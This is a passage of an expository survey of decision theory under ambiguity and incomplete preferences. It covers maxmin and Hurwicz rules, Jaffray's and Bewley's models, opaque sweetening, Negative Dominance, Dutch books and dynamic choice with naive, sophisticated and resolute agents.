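| Black sphere | −0.5 | 4 |
| Black cylinder | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| White sphere | −50 | 127 |
| White cylinder | −1 | 2.3 |

Under maxmin, the agent guesses "black cylinder". With α above about 0.29, it guesses "white sphere". An agent that assumed colour and shape to be independent would give white spheres a probability of 0.18 and would also guess "white sphere", with an expected utility of about 56.

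Once α can vary, an agent's choices no longer reveal its priors. Suppose one agent allows black any probability from 0 to 2/3 and has an α of 1/4. A second agent follows maxmin with a range from 1/6 to 1/2. Both give black a score of 1/6 and "red or yellow" a score of 1/2, and they agree about every other bet on the urn, even though the first has vaguer beliefs and the second is more cautious. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, cites such results as a reason not to equate the set of priors in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem with the agent's beliefs.

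Shrinking the set towards its centre is another way to moderate the agent's caution. Nehring discusses a model of this type and objects that the centre depends on how we describe the states. At the centre of the full range, black has probability 1/3. If we divide yellow into light and dark yellow, the centre gives black, light yellow and dark yellow 2/9 each. With the set shrunk by half, the value of the bet on black drops from 1/6 to 1/9, although nothing about the urn has changed. The Laplace rule has the same problem. The rule that weights the worst and best expectations avoids it, since the possible chances of drawing black still run from 0 to 2/3.

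### Jaffray's model

Jaffray arrived at a similar rule in 1989 by starting from complete ignorance. As Cohen and colleagues explain, he thought that a decision theory should make explicit use of all the objective information available. In Ellsberg's urn, the agent knows that the probability of red is 1/3 and that the probability of "black or yellow" is 2/3. It knows nothing about how the 2/3 is divided. Jaffray therefore applied a rule for complete ignorance within each cell of the known distribution:

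V(a) = Σ m(B)·[α·(best utility of a in B) + (1 − α)·(worst utility of a in B)],

where the sum runs over the cells B, and m(B) is the probability that belongs to B as a whole. In the urn, m is 1/3 for {red} and 2/3 for {black, yellow}. The bet on black scores 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × α = 2α/3, as before.

The cells may overlap, which makes the model suitable for missing data. In the medical trials discussed earlier, the patients whose results are missing belong to the cell {recovers, does not recover}. The standard treatment, with 50% known recoveries and 10% of the results missing, scores 0.5 + 0.1α. The new treatment, with 40% known recoveries and 50% of the results missing, scores 0.4 + 0.5α. The planner chooses the new treatment if α is above 1/4.

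The total probability of the cells that lie entirely within an event is a lower bound on the event's probability. This bound is 0 for black and 2/3 for "black or yellow". The function that assigns these bounds is a belief function. *Dempster-Belief Functions Are Based on the Principle of Complete Ignorance* (Wakker, 1999) interprets it as a "probability of certainty". On this interpretation, a random message tells the agent which cell contains the true state, and the belief in an event is the probability that the message will make the event certain.

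If α is fixed, Jaffray's formula gives a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. The lowest occurs when all of each cell's probability falls on the worst state in the cell, and the highest when it falls on the best. In Jaffray's general model, α can depend on how good and bad the outcomes in the cell are, so the agent could be more pessimistic when a cell contains a disaster. This flexibility may be realistic, since Cohen and colleagues report experiments in which people's attitudes to gains and losses were uncorrelated, as were their attitudes to risk and to complete uncertainty.

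The model cannot represent every kind of partial knowledge. Suppose there are three states, and the agent knows only that S₁ is at least as likely as S₂. This knowledge implies a lower bound on the probability of each event. A prior that gives S₁, S₂ and S₃ probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2 satisfies all these bounds, even though it makes S₂ more likely than S₁. An agent that keeps only the bounds therefore loses the comparison between S₁ and S₂. Maxmin expected utility can preserve it by using the original set of priors.

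Inside a cell, the model has the same problem with strict dominance as the classical rules for ignorance. If the 60 balls that are not red may be black, yellow or green, a bet on black and a bet on "black or yellow" both score 2α/3, although the second also wins if yellow is drawn. Wakker regards this as the most critical feature of the approach. He replies that expected utility theory also allows an act to dominate another without being preferred, if the states where it does better have probability zero. But yellow is not like a state with probability zero, because a bet on yellow alone also scores 2α/3.

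### From complete ignorance to ambiguity

Maxmin expected utility reduces to maximin if the set of priors contains every distribution, because the set then includes the one that puts all the probability on an act's worst state. It reduces to ordinary expected utility if the set contains only one prior. The acts A, B and C from Gustafsson's proof illustrate the cases in between.

| Set of priors | A = (2, 1, 1) | B = (1, 2, 2) | C = (2, 2, 1) | Condition that fails |
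|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distributions | 1 | 1 | 1 | Strict dominance |
| Every state has probability at least 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Duplicate-state invariance |
| S₁ at least 0.1, S₂ and S₃ at least 0.05 each | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.15 | Symmetry |

If all priors are allowed, the agent is indifferent between A and C, although C dominates A. Requiring every state to have at least some fixed positive probability, such as 0.1 or even 0.001, solves this problem. An act that is better in one state and at least as good in the others then has a higher expected utility under every prior, by at least a fixed amount.

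However, the ranking of A and B now depends on the list of states. Before we split the second state, A is (2, 1) and B is (1, 2), and both score 1.1 with a minimum probability of 0.1 per state. After the split, A still scores 1.1, but B scores 1.2 because its good outcome now occurs in two states, each with a minimum probability of 0.1.

The ranking changes because the agent uses "at least 0.1 for every state" to construct a new set of priors whenever the list of states changes, not because of maxmin itself. The agent could instead keep its original beliefs and divide the second state's minimum between the two parts, as in the last row of the table. Then A and B stay equal, but B and C do not. This violates symmetry, as unequal probabilities for the states did earlier.

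In all three rows, indifference is transitive because the agent gives each act a number. Nehring describes a refinement that keeps strict dominance without any minimum probabilities. The agent compares two acts using only extreme priors, which are those that are not averages of others in the set. It ignores any extreme prior under which the acts have the same expected utility, and compares each act's lowest expected utility under the rest. If all distributions are allowed, each extreme prior assigns probability 1 to one state, so the refinement is identical to the protective criterion, whose indifference is not transitive.

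According to Nehring, this is the only rule for complete ignorance that satisfies strict dominance, the preference for hedging, a requirement that the choice not depend on how we label or divide the states, and a condition somewhat weaker than menu consistency. Weakening strict dominance and adding continuity gives ordinary maxmin. So if we accept the other conditions, we must choose between strict dominance and transitive indifference, as in Gustafsson's proof.

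### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) deny that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, under which a choice is rational if the agent would not regret it after someone explained the analysis. They compare the choices to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two events to be more likely than one of the events alone. People are usually embarrassed when they see why this is impossible.

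Most of the consequences that Al-Najjar and Weinstein hold against ambiguity aversion arise only when an agent acts repeatedly and may change its plans after learning something new, so they do not show what is wrong with a single choice between bets on the urn. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these consequences reflect trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the single choice differently. In their account, people learn to avoid bets with unknown odds because, outside the laboratory, whoever proposes a bet may be able to influence the odds. People then wrongly apply this habit in experiments. The scores in the urn fit this explanation well. Suppose an opponent fills the urn after hearing which bet the agent has chosen. If the agent bets on black, the opponent puts in no black balls and the agent's chance of winning is 0. If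 it bets on "red or yellow", the opponent puts in no yellow balls and the chance is 1/3. These are the maxmin scores, so maxmin is the right rule against such an opponent.

People may well acquire their aversion to ambiguity this way, but the aversion need not be a mistake when there is no opponent. Gilboa and colleagues describe a public health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborn babies. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the probabilities. The official may have to face bereaved parents whatever the decision, and an arbitrarily chosen prior would be a poor justification for it, even though no opponent is manipulating the odds.

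Gilboa and colleagues argue more generally, as in the cydophines example, that coherence is not enough for rationality. Someone certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but the belief is irrational because it contradicts the evidence. When the evidence doesn't support any particular probability, the agent can fall back on a default option or consider the worst case. Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither approach is perfectly rational. They find the sure-thing principle compelling and regard violating it as a drawback, but think acting on a made-up probability may be worse.

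One weakness of this argument is that a set of priors can be arbitrary too. The official would need to judge how high the vaccine's death rate could plausibly be, and under maxmin the decision may depend entirely on that figure. Nehring concedes that a sharp boundary between reasonable and unreasonable priors is somewhat unnatural. The contents of Ellsberg's urn determine the boundary, but few practical problems are so clear.

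Gilboa and colleagues also think that the sure-thing principle has less force in some cases than in others. In another of Ellsberg's examples, one urn has 50 black and 50 red balls, and a second has 100 black or red balls in an unknown proportion. People typically prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. To show that this violates the principle, we need states that specify a draw from both urns. The bets "black from the first urn" and "red from the second" then have the same outcome whenever the two balls differ in colour. Both win if the first ball is black and the second red, and both lose if the first is red and the second black. If we exchange the win and the loss in these two states, the bets become "black from the second urn" and "red from the first", and people's preference reverses. The principle has less force here because the agent will draw from only one urn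 and so will never find out whether the colours differed, whereas in the three-colour case it can see whether the ball is yellow.

Nehring agrees with part of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism. He thinks the standard models permit Ellsberg's choices without explaining why a lack of evidence should justify them. An agent might make the same choices simply because it dislikes one source of risk more than another. In his view, an agent that lacks evidence should suspend judgement between some acts and look for the choice that is best supported by all its priors together.

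He illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager. There are m faiths, each with a different god. At most one of these gods exists, and the agent has no idea which, if any. A secular life has utility −10 if a god exists and 0 otherwise. Following a faith has utility 9 if its god exists, −11 if another does, and −1 if none does. Because the faiths are in the same position, the only way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to pick one at random. If a god exists, picking at random has an expected utility of −11 + 20/m, which is below −10 when there are more than 20 faiths. The secular life is then better whether or not a god exists, and Nehring concludes that the agent should choose it.

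This reasoning would not apply if the agent could choose only between one faith and a secular life, because it depends on the rival faiths being available. Nehring therefore thinks that an agent under ambiguity should keep independence and accept that its choices may depend on the menu. An agent that instead gives up independence to stay consistent between menus becomes ambiguity averse, which he calls a "semi-rational" response.

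The two sides disagree less than the original criticism suggests. In their *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and the economist Truman Bewley with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics, since the standard theory does not explain what makes a belief reasonable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to models that keep preferences complete and relax the sure-thing principle, but they do not extend their objections to Bewley's approach, which gives up completeness.

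## Ambiguity with incomplete preferences

An agent with maxmin expected utility ranks every pair of acts but gives up independence. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) keeps independence and gives up completeness instead.

Completeness had critics from the start. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted whether it was an appropriate or even convenient idealization. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that he found the axiom hard to accept even as a standard for rational agents.

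### The unanimity rule

Bewley's agent has a set of priors and follows the unanimity rule, so it strictly prefers one act to another only if every prior in the set gives the first a higher expected utility. Suppose that, given the agent's evidence, its priors for an event E range from 0.3 to 0.7. It can buy a bet for 5 that pays 10 if E happens, with both amounts in utility. If E has probability p, the bet's expected gain is 10p − 5, which is −2 at p = 0.3 and +2 at p = 0.7. The agent therefore prefers neither buying nor refusing.

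The agent isn't indifferent either, because indifference would require the two options to have the same expected utility under every prior. With an extra 1 for buying, the expected gain runs from −1 to +3, and the agent still has no preference. It would prefer buying only if the bonus exceeded 2. Weak preference is transitive in this theory, so the smaller bonus's failure to create a preference shows that the agent's preferences are incomplete. Bewley suspects that economists often describe such incompleteness as intransitive indifference because choices alone do not distinguish the two.

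The agent prefers buying the bet to doing nothing at prices below 3, and selling it to doing nothing at prices above 7. Between those prices, it prefers neither trade to doing nothing. Bewley uses this range to explain why people who disagree about the future so rarely bet with each other. If each person had a single probability for E, any difference between the two probabilities would allow a bet that both wanted. Under the unanimity rule, they both want to bet only if one person's lowest probability for E is higher than the other's highest. For the same reason, two people who face very different risks may fail to insure each other.

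When outcomes are utilities, Bewley's main axioms are as follows:

- Strict preference is transitive, and the agent never strictly prefers an act to itself.
- Strict dominance holds.
- Independence holds for strict preference.
- Continuity: a small enough change to an act does not overturn a strict preference.
- If the agent knows the probability of an event, it values a bet on the event accordingly.

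An agent with these preferences follows the unanimity rule for some closed and convex set of priors, each of which gives every state a positive probability. The preferences still satisfy independence because mixing both acts with a third multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by the same positive number under every prior, which leaves their ranking under each prior unchanged. The preferences are complete only if the set contains a single prior.

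In Ellsberg's urn, the agent has a preferential gap between betting on red and betting on black, and another between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". It can therefore make the typical choices without violating independence, but its preferences don't explain why most people make those choices.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

An agent can also have gaps when it knows all the probabilities. Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and showed that there is still a utility function that gives every preferred lottery a higher expected utility. But this function ranks all lotteries, including pairs that the agent doesn't rank, so we can't recover the agent's preferences from it. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of utility functions. Their theorem says that preferences over lotteries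 satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)·u(o) for every u in U.

The unanimity rule applies here too, with utility functions in place of priors. For example, the agent that cannot rank a career in law and a career in an orchestra might have two utility functions. One gives law 10 and the orchestra 0, and the other reverses these values. A raise that adds 1 to law under both functions makes its utilities 11 and 1, so the two functions still rank the careers differently.

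*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls the two kinds of doubt "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". The difference matters in practice because more evidence about E would narrow the 0.3 to 0.7 range, but the agent might know everything about both careers and still be unable to rank them. In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2021) propose separate measures for beliefs and tastes, with methods that give people an incentive to reveal how incomplete each is.

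An agent may be in doubt about both probabilities and values. *The shape of incomplete preferences* represents such an agent's preferences by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a utility function. Without further axioms, these utility functions can assign an outcome different utilities in different states. Bewley's theory excludes doubt about values because it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete once the state is known.

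### Choosing when preferences run out

Incomplete preferences often don't determine what the agent should choose. Suppose the agent can take one of three options for free: a bet that pays 10 if E happens, a bet that pays 10 if E doesn't happen, or a sure 4.

| Option | Expected utility if p = 0.3 | Expected utility if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on E | 3 | 7 |
| Bet against E | 7 | 3 |
| Sure 4 | 4 | 4 |

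One rule, usually called maximality, permits any option that no other option beats, so it permits all three here. A stricter rule, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called E-admissibility, permits an option only if it is best under at least one prior in the set. This excludes the sure 4, because one of the two bets is worth at least 5 whatever the value of p.

If an agent must pick one of the three options outright, it can reasonably defend taking the sure 4 by saying that it prefers neither bet to the 4. But if it can toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take, it has an even chance of 10 whether or not E happens. The toss is worth 5 under every prior, so the unanimity rule ranks it above the sure 4. With finitely many options and a closed, convex set of priors, the two rules always agree once the agent can randomize, because if an option isn't best under any prior, some mixture of the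 others is better under every prior.

Both rules can still leave the agent with many permissible options. Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, under which the agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. It won't exchange the sure 4 for either bet, or either bet for the sure 4. Bewley claims only that inertia is compatible with rationality, not that rationality requires it. He uses it to answer the charge that gaps in an agent's preferences make it a money pump.

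Inertia can harm an agent who plans badly. In one of Bewley's examples, someone borrows against a future income that will be low with a probability between 1/6 and 1/3. The borrower ignores a small chance that an insurer will offer cover against low income. If the offer comes, the cover is worth buying under some priors but not others, so inertia leads the borrower to decline. But borrowing slightly more at the start, and planning to buy a little cover if the offer came, would have been better under every prior.

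Nehring's *A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance* looks for a compromise between the priors by treating the extreme priors as players in a bargaining game and applying the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. This solution measures each player's gain as a share of the most that player could have gained, and gives all players the same share, as large as possible.

To see how this differs from maxmin, suppose the bet against E pays 20, so that it is worth 14 if p = 0.3 and 6 if p = 0.7. The bet on E is still worth 3 and 7, and the agent may randomize between the two. Choosing by a fair coin toss yields an expected utility of 8.5 if p = 0.3 and 6.5 if p = 0.7. Measured from the worse bet under each prior, the gain is 5.5 of a possible 11 under the first prior and 0.5 of a possible 1 under the second, which is half the maximum in both cases. Maxmin would have the agent take the bet on E with probability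 2/3, because this makes the expected utility about 6.67 under both priors.

The compromise depends on the whole menu, because a new option can raise the maximum gain under one prior and so change every prior's share. Nehring accepts this because he thinks the best option is the best compromise, which need not win every pairwise comparison. But an agent that chooses this way can be manipulated by changing the menu, just as an agent using minimax regret can.

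### Completing preferences with caution

The agent could also complete its preferences. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent with two preference relations. A preference is objectively rational if the agent could convince others that the preference is right, and subjectively rational if nobody could convince the agent that it is wrong. The objective relation may be incomplete, but the subjective relation must be complete because it determines what the agent does.

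In the working-paper version, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) compare this with the difference between criminal and civil law. A criminal court acquits by default unless the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil court has no default and must find for one side even when the case is close. Bewley's inertia resembles the criminal court's default. Gilboa and colleagues worry that if a theory describes only the provable preferences, the agent's actual decisions might violate even basic requirements such as transitivity.

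The objective relation satisfies independence, because a proof that f is at least as good as g extends to mixtures of f and g with a third act. It is also complete for constant acts, so the agent is unsure only about facts. With transitivity, monotonicity and continuity, these conditions lead to a unanimity rule, under which f is at least as good as g exactly when every prior in a set gives f at least as high an expected utility. If the set contains every distribution, the rule ranks acts by dominance alone.

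The case for independence is weaker for the subjective relation. An agent that knows nothing about an event E may treat a bet on E and an equal bet against it as equally good because it has no reason to favour either. Independence would then imply that an even mixture of the two is no better than either bet, but the agent can defend preferring the mixture as a hedge, as in Ellsberg's urn.

Two further axioms connect the relations. Consistency requires that if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good. Under Default to Certainty, if an uncertain act is not objectively at least as good as a constant act, the agent chooses the constant act. Together with a complete, transitive and continuous subjective relation, these axioms yield maxmin expected utility. We can see why from how much the bet that pays 10 on E is worth to the agent.

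1. Compare the bet with a sure 3.5. If p = 0.3, the bet is worth only 3, so the agent cannot prove that it is at least as good as 3.5. By Default to Certainty, it takes the 3.5. The same is true of every sure amount above 3.
2. Compare the bet with a sure amount of 3 or less. Every prior gives the bet at least that much, so by Consistency the bet is at least as good.
3. The bet is therefore worth exactly 3 to the agent, which is its lowest expected utility over the set of priors.

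The same reasoning fixes the value of every other act, and transitivity then ranks all acts by these values. Gilboa and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker axiom, Caution, which requires only that a constant act be at least as good as an uncertain one when there is no proof in favour of the uncertain one. For this version they must also assume independence for constant acts. In both versions, the preference for hedging follows from the agent's caution and is not assumed.

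Gilboa and colleagues consider Caution a much more demanding axiom than Consistency. Without Caution, an agent that satisfies the other axioms for maxmin expected utility may apply maxmin to a smaller set of priors. If the agent also satisfies independence, this set contains a single prior and the agent maximizes expected utility. It could then value the bet at any amount from 3 to 7, depending on its prior. So an agent with incomplete preferences can end up with either maxmin expected utility or expected utility, depending on whether it would rather favour certainty or keep independence.

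### Opaque sweetening

The best-known objection to gaps in preferences under uncertainty comes from a puzzle called opaque sweetening, which the philosopher Caspar Hare published in 2010. The agent in the earlier example cannot rank the law and the orchestra, and still could not if either came with an extra $500. It must now choose a prospect without seeing how a fair coin has landed.

| | Heads | Tails |
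|---|---|---|
| Plain prospect | Law | Orchestra |
| Sweetened prospect | Orchestra plus $500 | Law plus $500 |

The sweetened prospect has the better chances, because both prospects offer each career with a probability of one half, but the sweetened one adds $500 to whichever career the agent gets. If the coin landed heads, however, the choice is between a career in law and a slightly better-paid career in an orchestra, and the agent has no preference. It has no preference if the coin landed tails either, so it knows that it would not prefer the sweetened prospect if it could see the coin.

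Each side of the puzzle relies on a general principle. Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer one prospect to another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a higher chance of reaching some level. The rival principle says that the agent need not prefer a prospect if there is no state in which its outcome is at least as good as the other's. These principles cannot conflict if the agent's preferences are complete, because an outcome that is not at least as good must then be worse. Someone who accepts both principles therefore has a reason to reject incomplete preferences.

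Defenders of preference gaps have to give up either the state-by-state principle or Stochastic Dominance. According to *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024), Miriam Schoenfield, Adam Bales and colleagues, and Ryan Doody keep the state-by-state principle, so for them the plain prospect is permissible. This view is called deferentialism because the agent defers to the preferences it would have if it knew more. Hare, Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject the state-by-state principle. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) also supports Bader's view that Stochastic Dominance gives the right result in Hare's case.

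A simple argument supports their side. Swapping the two outcomes of the sweetened prospect gives a new prospect, with the better-paid law job on heads and the better-paid orchestra job on tails. This new prospect is better than the plain one in both states. Because the coin is fair, it also offers the same chance of each outcome as the original sweetened prospect. A deferentialist must therefore hold that it matters which side of the coin goes with which career, even though the agent cares only about the careers and the money. The deferentialist cannot justify this by appealing to ignorance, because the agent knows that heads and tails are equally probable.

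Francis and Gustafsson also defend Stochastic Dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They reject two standard arguments for the rival principle, one from what the agent would prefer with full information and one from the primacy of final outcomes. The argument from full information seems weak. Seeing the coin would only force the agent to compare the law with the orchestra, which it can't do, and would give it no reason to choose the plain prospect. Before seeing the coin, the agent doesn't need this comparison, because both prospects offer the same chance of each career.

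### Lotteries with no better outcome

Stochastic Dominance therefore looks like the better principle, but Lederman uses a weaker rival, Negative Dominance, to raise a harder problem. Negative Dominance allows an agent to strictly prefer one lottery to another only if it strictly prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. In Hare's case, the agent prefers the law with $500 extra to the law without it, so Negative Dominance doesn't forbid choosing the sweetened prospect. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with Stochastic Dominance.

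However, it conflicts with independence if the agent has enough gaps. Lederman's example is a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what she has and trading two apples for four oranges. If a fair coin decides which of these trades she makes, she gains one apple and one orange on average, which she would certainly prefer to gaining nothing. But she will end up with one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has.

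An example with a set of utility functions shows where the two lines of thought diverge. Let an apple be worth w and an orange 1 − w, where w can be anything from 0 to 1. The trade that gains apples is worth 6w − 2, which is negative if w is below 1/3. The trade that gains oranges is worth 4 − 6w, which is negative if w is above 2/3. The coin toss is worth 1 whatever w is. So the unanimity rule for utilities favours the toss but neither trade, which violates Negative Dominance.

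One solution would be to restrict gaps so that no such pair of trades exists. Lederman finds this implausible, because the consumer could then be undecided about giving up oranges for apples but never about giving up apples for oranges. He prefers to keep Negative Dominance and reject independence, and he constructs a consistent theory that does so.

Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue against gaps themselves. Their argument concerns which outcomes are better overall rather than what one agent prefers. Suppose the life of an artist and the life of a banker are incomparable, even if the artist's life is slightly improved. A fair coin determines which lives two people will have.

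| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | One person is an artist, the other a banker | The same two lives, with the people exchanged |
| Lottery 2 | Both are slightly better-off artists | Both are bankers |

Under either lottery, each person has an even chance of each life, but lottery 2 improves the artist's life. Lottery 2 therefore gives both people better prospects, so a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good implies that it is better overall. Yet a world with two artists, or two bankers, seems incomparable with a world that has one of each. If so, no outcome of lottery 2 is better than any outcome of lottery 1, and by Negative Dominance lottery 2 is not better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that we should doubt the original claim that the two lives are incomparable.

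They allow that a defender of incomparability could instead reject one of the principles, and they think Negative Dominance is the natural one to reject. Rejecting it is especially plausible if a gap means that it is indeterminate which of several complete rankings is correct, because Lottery 2 is then better on each of those rankings, just as the fruit lottery is better at every exchange rate. But a deferentialist cannot reject Negative Dominance, because the state-by-state principle implies it.

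| Position | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Schoenfield, Bales and colleagues, Doody | Stochastic Dominance |
| Hare, Bader, Rabinowicz, Francis and Gustafsson | The state-by-state principle |
| Lederman | Independence |
| Unanimity over a set of utility functions | Negative Dominance |
| Tarsney and colleagues | Incomparable outcomes |

The force of Negative Dominance seems to depend on why the consumer's preferences are incomplete. If she is undecided between exchange rates for apples and oranges, she has a good reason to enter the fruit lottery, because every rate she considers favours it. If she thinks no exchange rate applies to them, the average of one apple and one orange doesn't give her that reason.

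All these arguments require outcomes that cannot be ranked, so they count against incomplete preferences that come from doubt about values more than those that come from doubt about facts. Bewley's agent ranks all final outcomes and never violates Negative Dominance, because if one act has higher expected utility than another under even one prior, at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's.

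One could try to extend the objection to doubt about facts by treating bets as outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets a bet that pays 10 if E is true or a bet that pays 10 if E is false, and the alternative is a sure 4.5. Bewley's agent prefers neither bet to the 4.5, but it prefers the toss to the 4.5 because the toss is worth 5 under every prior. The agent can reply that a bet is not a final outcome, since the agent will end up with either 10 or nothing. Making its preferences complete would not remove the problem, because a maxmin agent, whose preferences are complete, values each bet at 3 and so strictly prefers the 4.5 to both, yet also prefers the toss to the 4.5.

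## Do departures from expected utility lead to sure losses?

Coherence arguments try to prove that an agent's own preferences will make it lose something it values, usually by describing a series of bets or trades. Such a proof would be harder to dismiss than many of the objections so far, which an agent can answer by rejecting the principle behind them, as deferentialists reject Stochastic Dominance. Whether coherence arguments succeed depends largely on what they assume about how the agent plans.

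### Dutch books

Suppose an agent will pay 6 for a bet that pays 10 if an event E happens, and 6 for a bet that pays 10 if E does not happen, with all amounts in utility. A bookmaker who sells it both bets collects 12 and pays out 10 whatever happens, so the agent is sure to lose 2. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The standard Dutch book argument, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, assumes that the agent has a single price for each bet, at which it would either buy or sell. The agent can then avoid Dutch books only if its prices, as fractions of the prize, obey the laws of probability.

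A single price makes sense when the agent knows the chances. *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley 2012) starts with an urn of 100 marbles, 30 red and 70 yellow. A reasonable bettor should pay up to 0.7 for a bet that returns 1 if the next marble is yellow. If the bettor knew only that between 50 and 80 of the marbles were yellow, it could set two prices, as Bewley's agent does, and buy the bet below 0.5 but sell it only above 0.8. The statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of such prices in a 1991 book.

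Nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent that trades this way. The agent buys a bet only for less than the bet's lowest expected value across its set of priors, and sells only for more than the highest, so every trade has a positive expected gain under each prior. The trades together therefore have a positive expected gain too, which would be impossible if they lost money in every state.

An optimistic agent is more vulnerable. Suppose it knows nothing about E and uses the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.6. It values each of the two bets at 6, so it will accept the Dutch book if it evaluates them separately. But if it considers everything it holds, it will buy only one. After paying 6 for the bet on E, it will either gain 4 or lose 6, a position it values at 0. Paying 6 for the other bet would turn this into a certain loss of 2, so the agent refuses. Any agent will likewise avoid a sure loss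 if it scores its total holdings, gives a higher score when every outcome is higher, and never makes a trade that lowers its score. Dutch books are therefore a stronger objection to pricing bets in isolation than to departing from expected utility.

### Refusing a sure gain

An agent that avoids sure losses may still miss sure gains. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, considers an agent whose probability for a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent cares only about money. It knows it will receive two offers in quick succession and will learn nothing about H in between.

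| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected gain at 0.1 | Expected gain at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one of the bets, because accepting both is better than refusing both whether or not H is true. An agent with a precise probability always accepts at least one, since A has a positive expected gain if the probability of H is below 0.6, and B does if it is above 0.4. Under the unanimity rule, each bet is optional, so an agent may refuse both. It then loses nothing but gives up a certain $5.

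Elga rejects several ways of preventing this. The agent could always use the midpoint of its range, 0.45, and accept both bets. But a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent, and an exact price seems unjustified when the evidence is too poor to support an exact probability. The agent could instead discard the priors that are inconsistent with its past choices. After refusing A, it would keep only those from 0.6 to 0.8, and it would accept B. But by the same rule, someone who put on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket would become more confident of rain without learning anything about the weather.

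The agent could also keep its beliefs unchanged and plan to accept B if it refuses A. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused A, accepting B has the same possible consequences for her as it would if nobody had offered her A. Elga therefore thinks rationality can't require her to accept B in the first case and allow her to refuse it in the second.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler also denies that Elga has made his case.

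An agent that follows maxmin expected utility can avoid refusing both bets just by looking ahead. Elga lists maxmin among the rules that can permit refusing both, which is correct if the agent considers each bet separately, because their lowest expected gains are −$5 and −$7.50. But an agent that looks ahead will see that if it accepts A, it will also accept B, because B raises its lowest expected gain from −$5 to $5. If it refuses A, it will refuse B too and get nothing. It therefore accepts A and then B, without relying on a plan that it might later want to abandon. Elga's complaint about exact prices also has less force against maxmin. The agent would buy the $100 ticket for at most $10 and sell it for at least $80, and the gap between these prices reflects its lack of evidence.

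Looking ahead doesn't help an agent that follows the unanimity rule. Once it has accepted A, adding B changes its expected gain by anything from −$7.50 to $10, so it has no preference between accepting and rejecting B and can't predict that it will accept B. This agent needs something like the plan that Elga rejects.

### Changes of plan

Maxmin agents have trouble when they learn something between their choices. Suppose someone has drawn a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, without showing it to the agent. The agent values money linearly and must choose between two contracts:

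- The red contract pays $100 if the ball is red or yellow.
- The black contract pays $100 if the ball is black or yellow.

The agent will then learn whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent may switch contracts for $10.

At the start, the lowest expected payment is about $33 for the red contract and $67 for the black one, so the agent's first choice is to take the black contract and keep it. Suppose it then learns that the ball is not yellow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard way to update a set of priors is to update each prior in it. The probability of red then ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected payment is still about $33 for the red contract but has fallen to $0 for the black one, so the agent now wants to pay $10 to switch.

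The outcome depends on whether the agent anticipates that it may later want to abandon its plan. A naive agent picks the plan it likes best without considering whether it will follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best option given those predictions. A resolute agent picks the plan it likes best and sticks to it.

| Agent | What it does | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
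|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Takes the black contract, then pays to switch | $90 | −$10 | $100 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the red contract and keeps it | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Resolute | Takes the black contract and keeps it | $0 | $100 | $100 |

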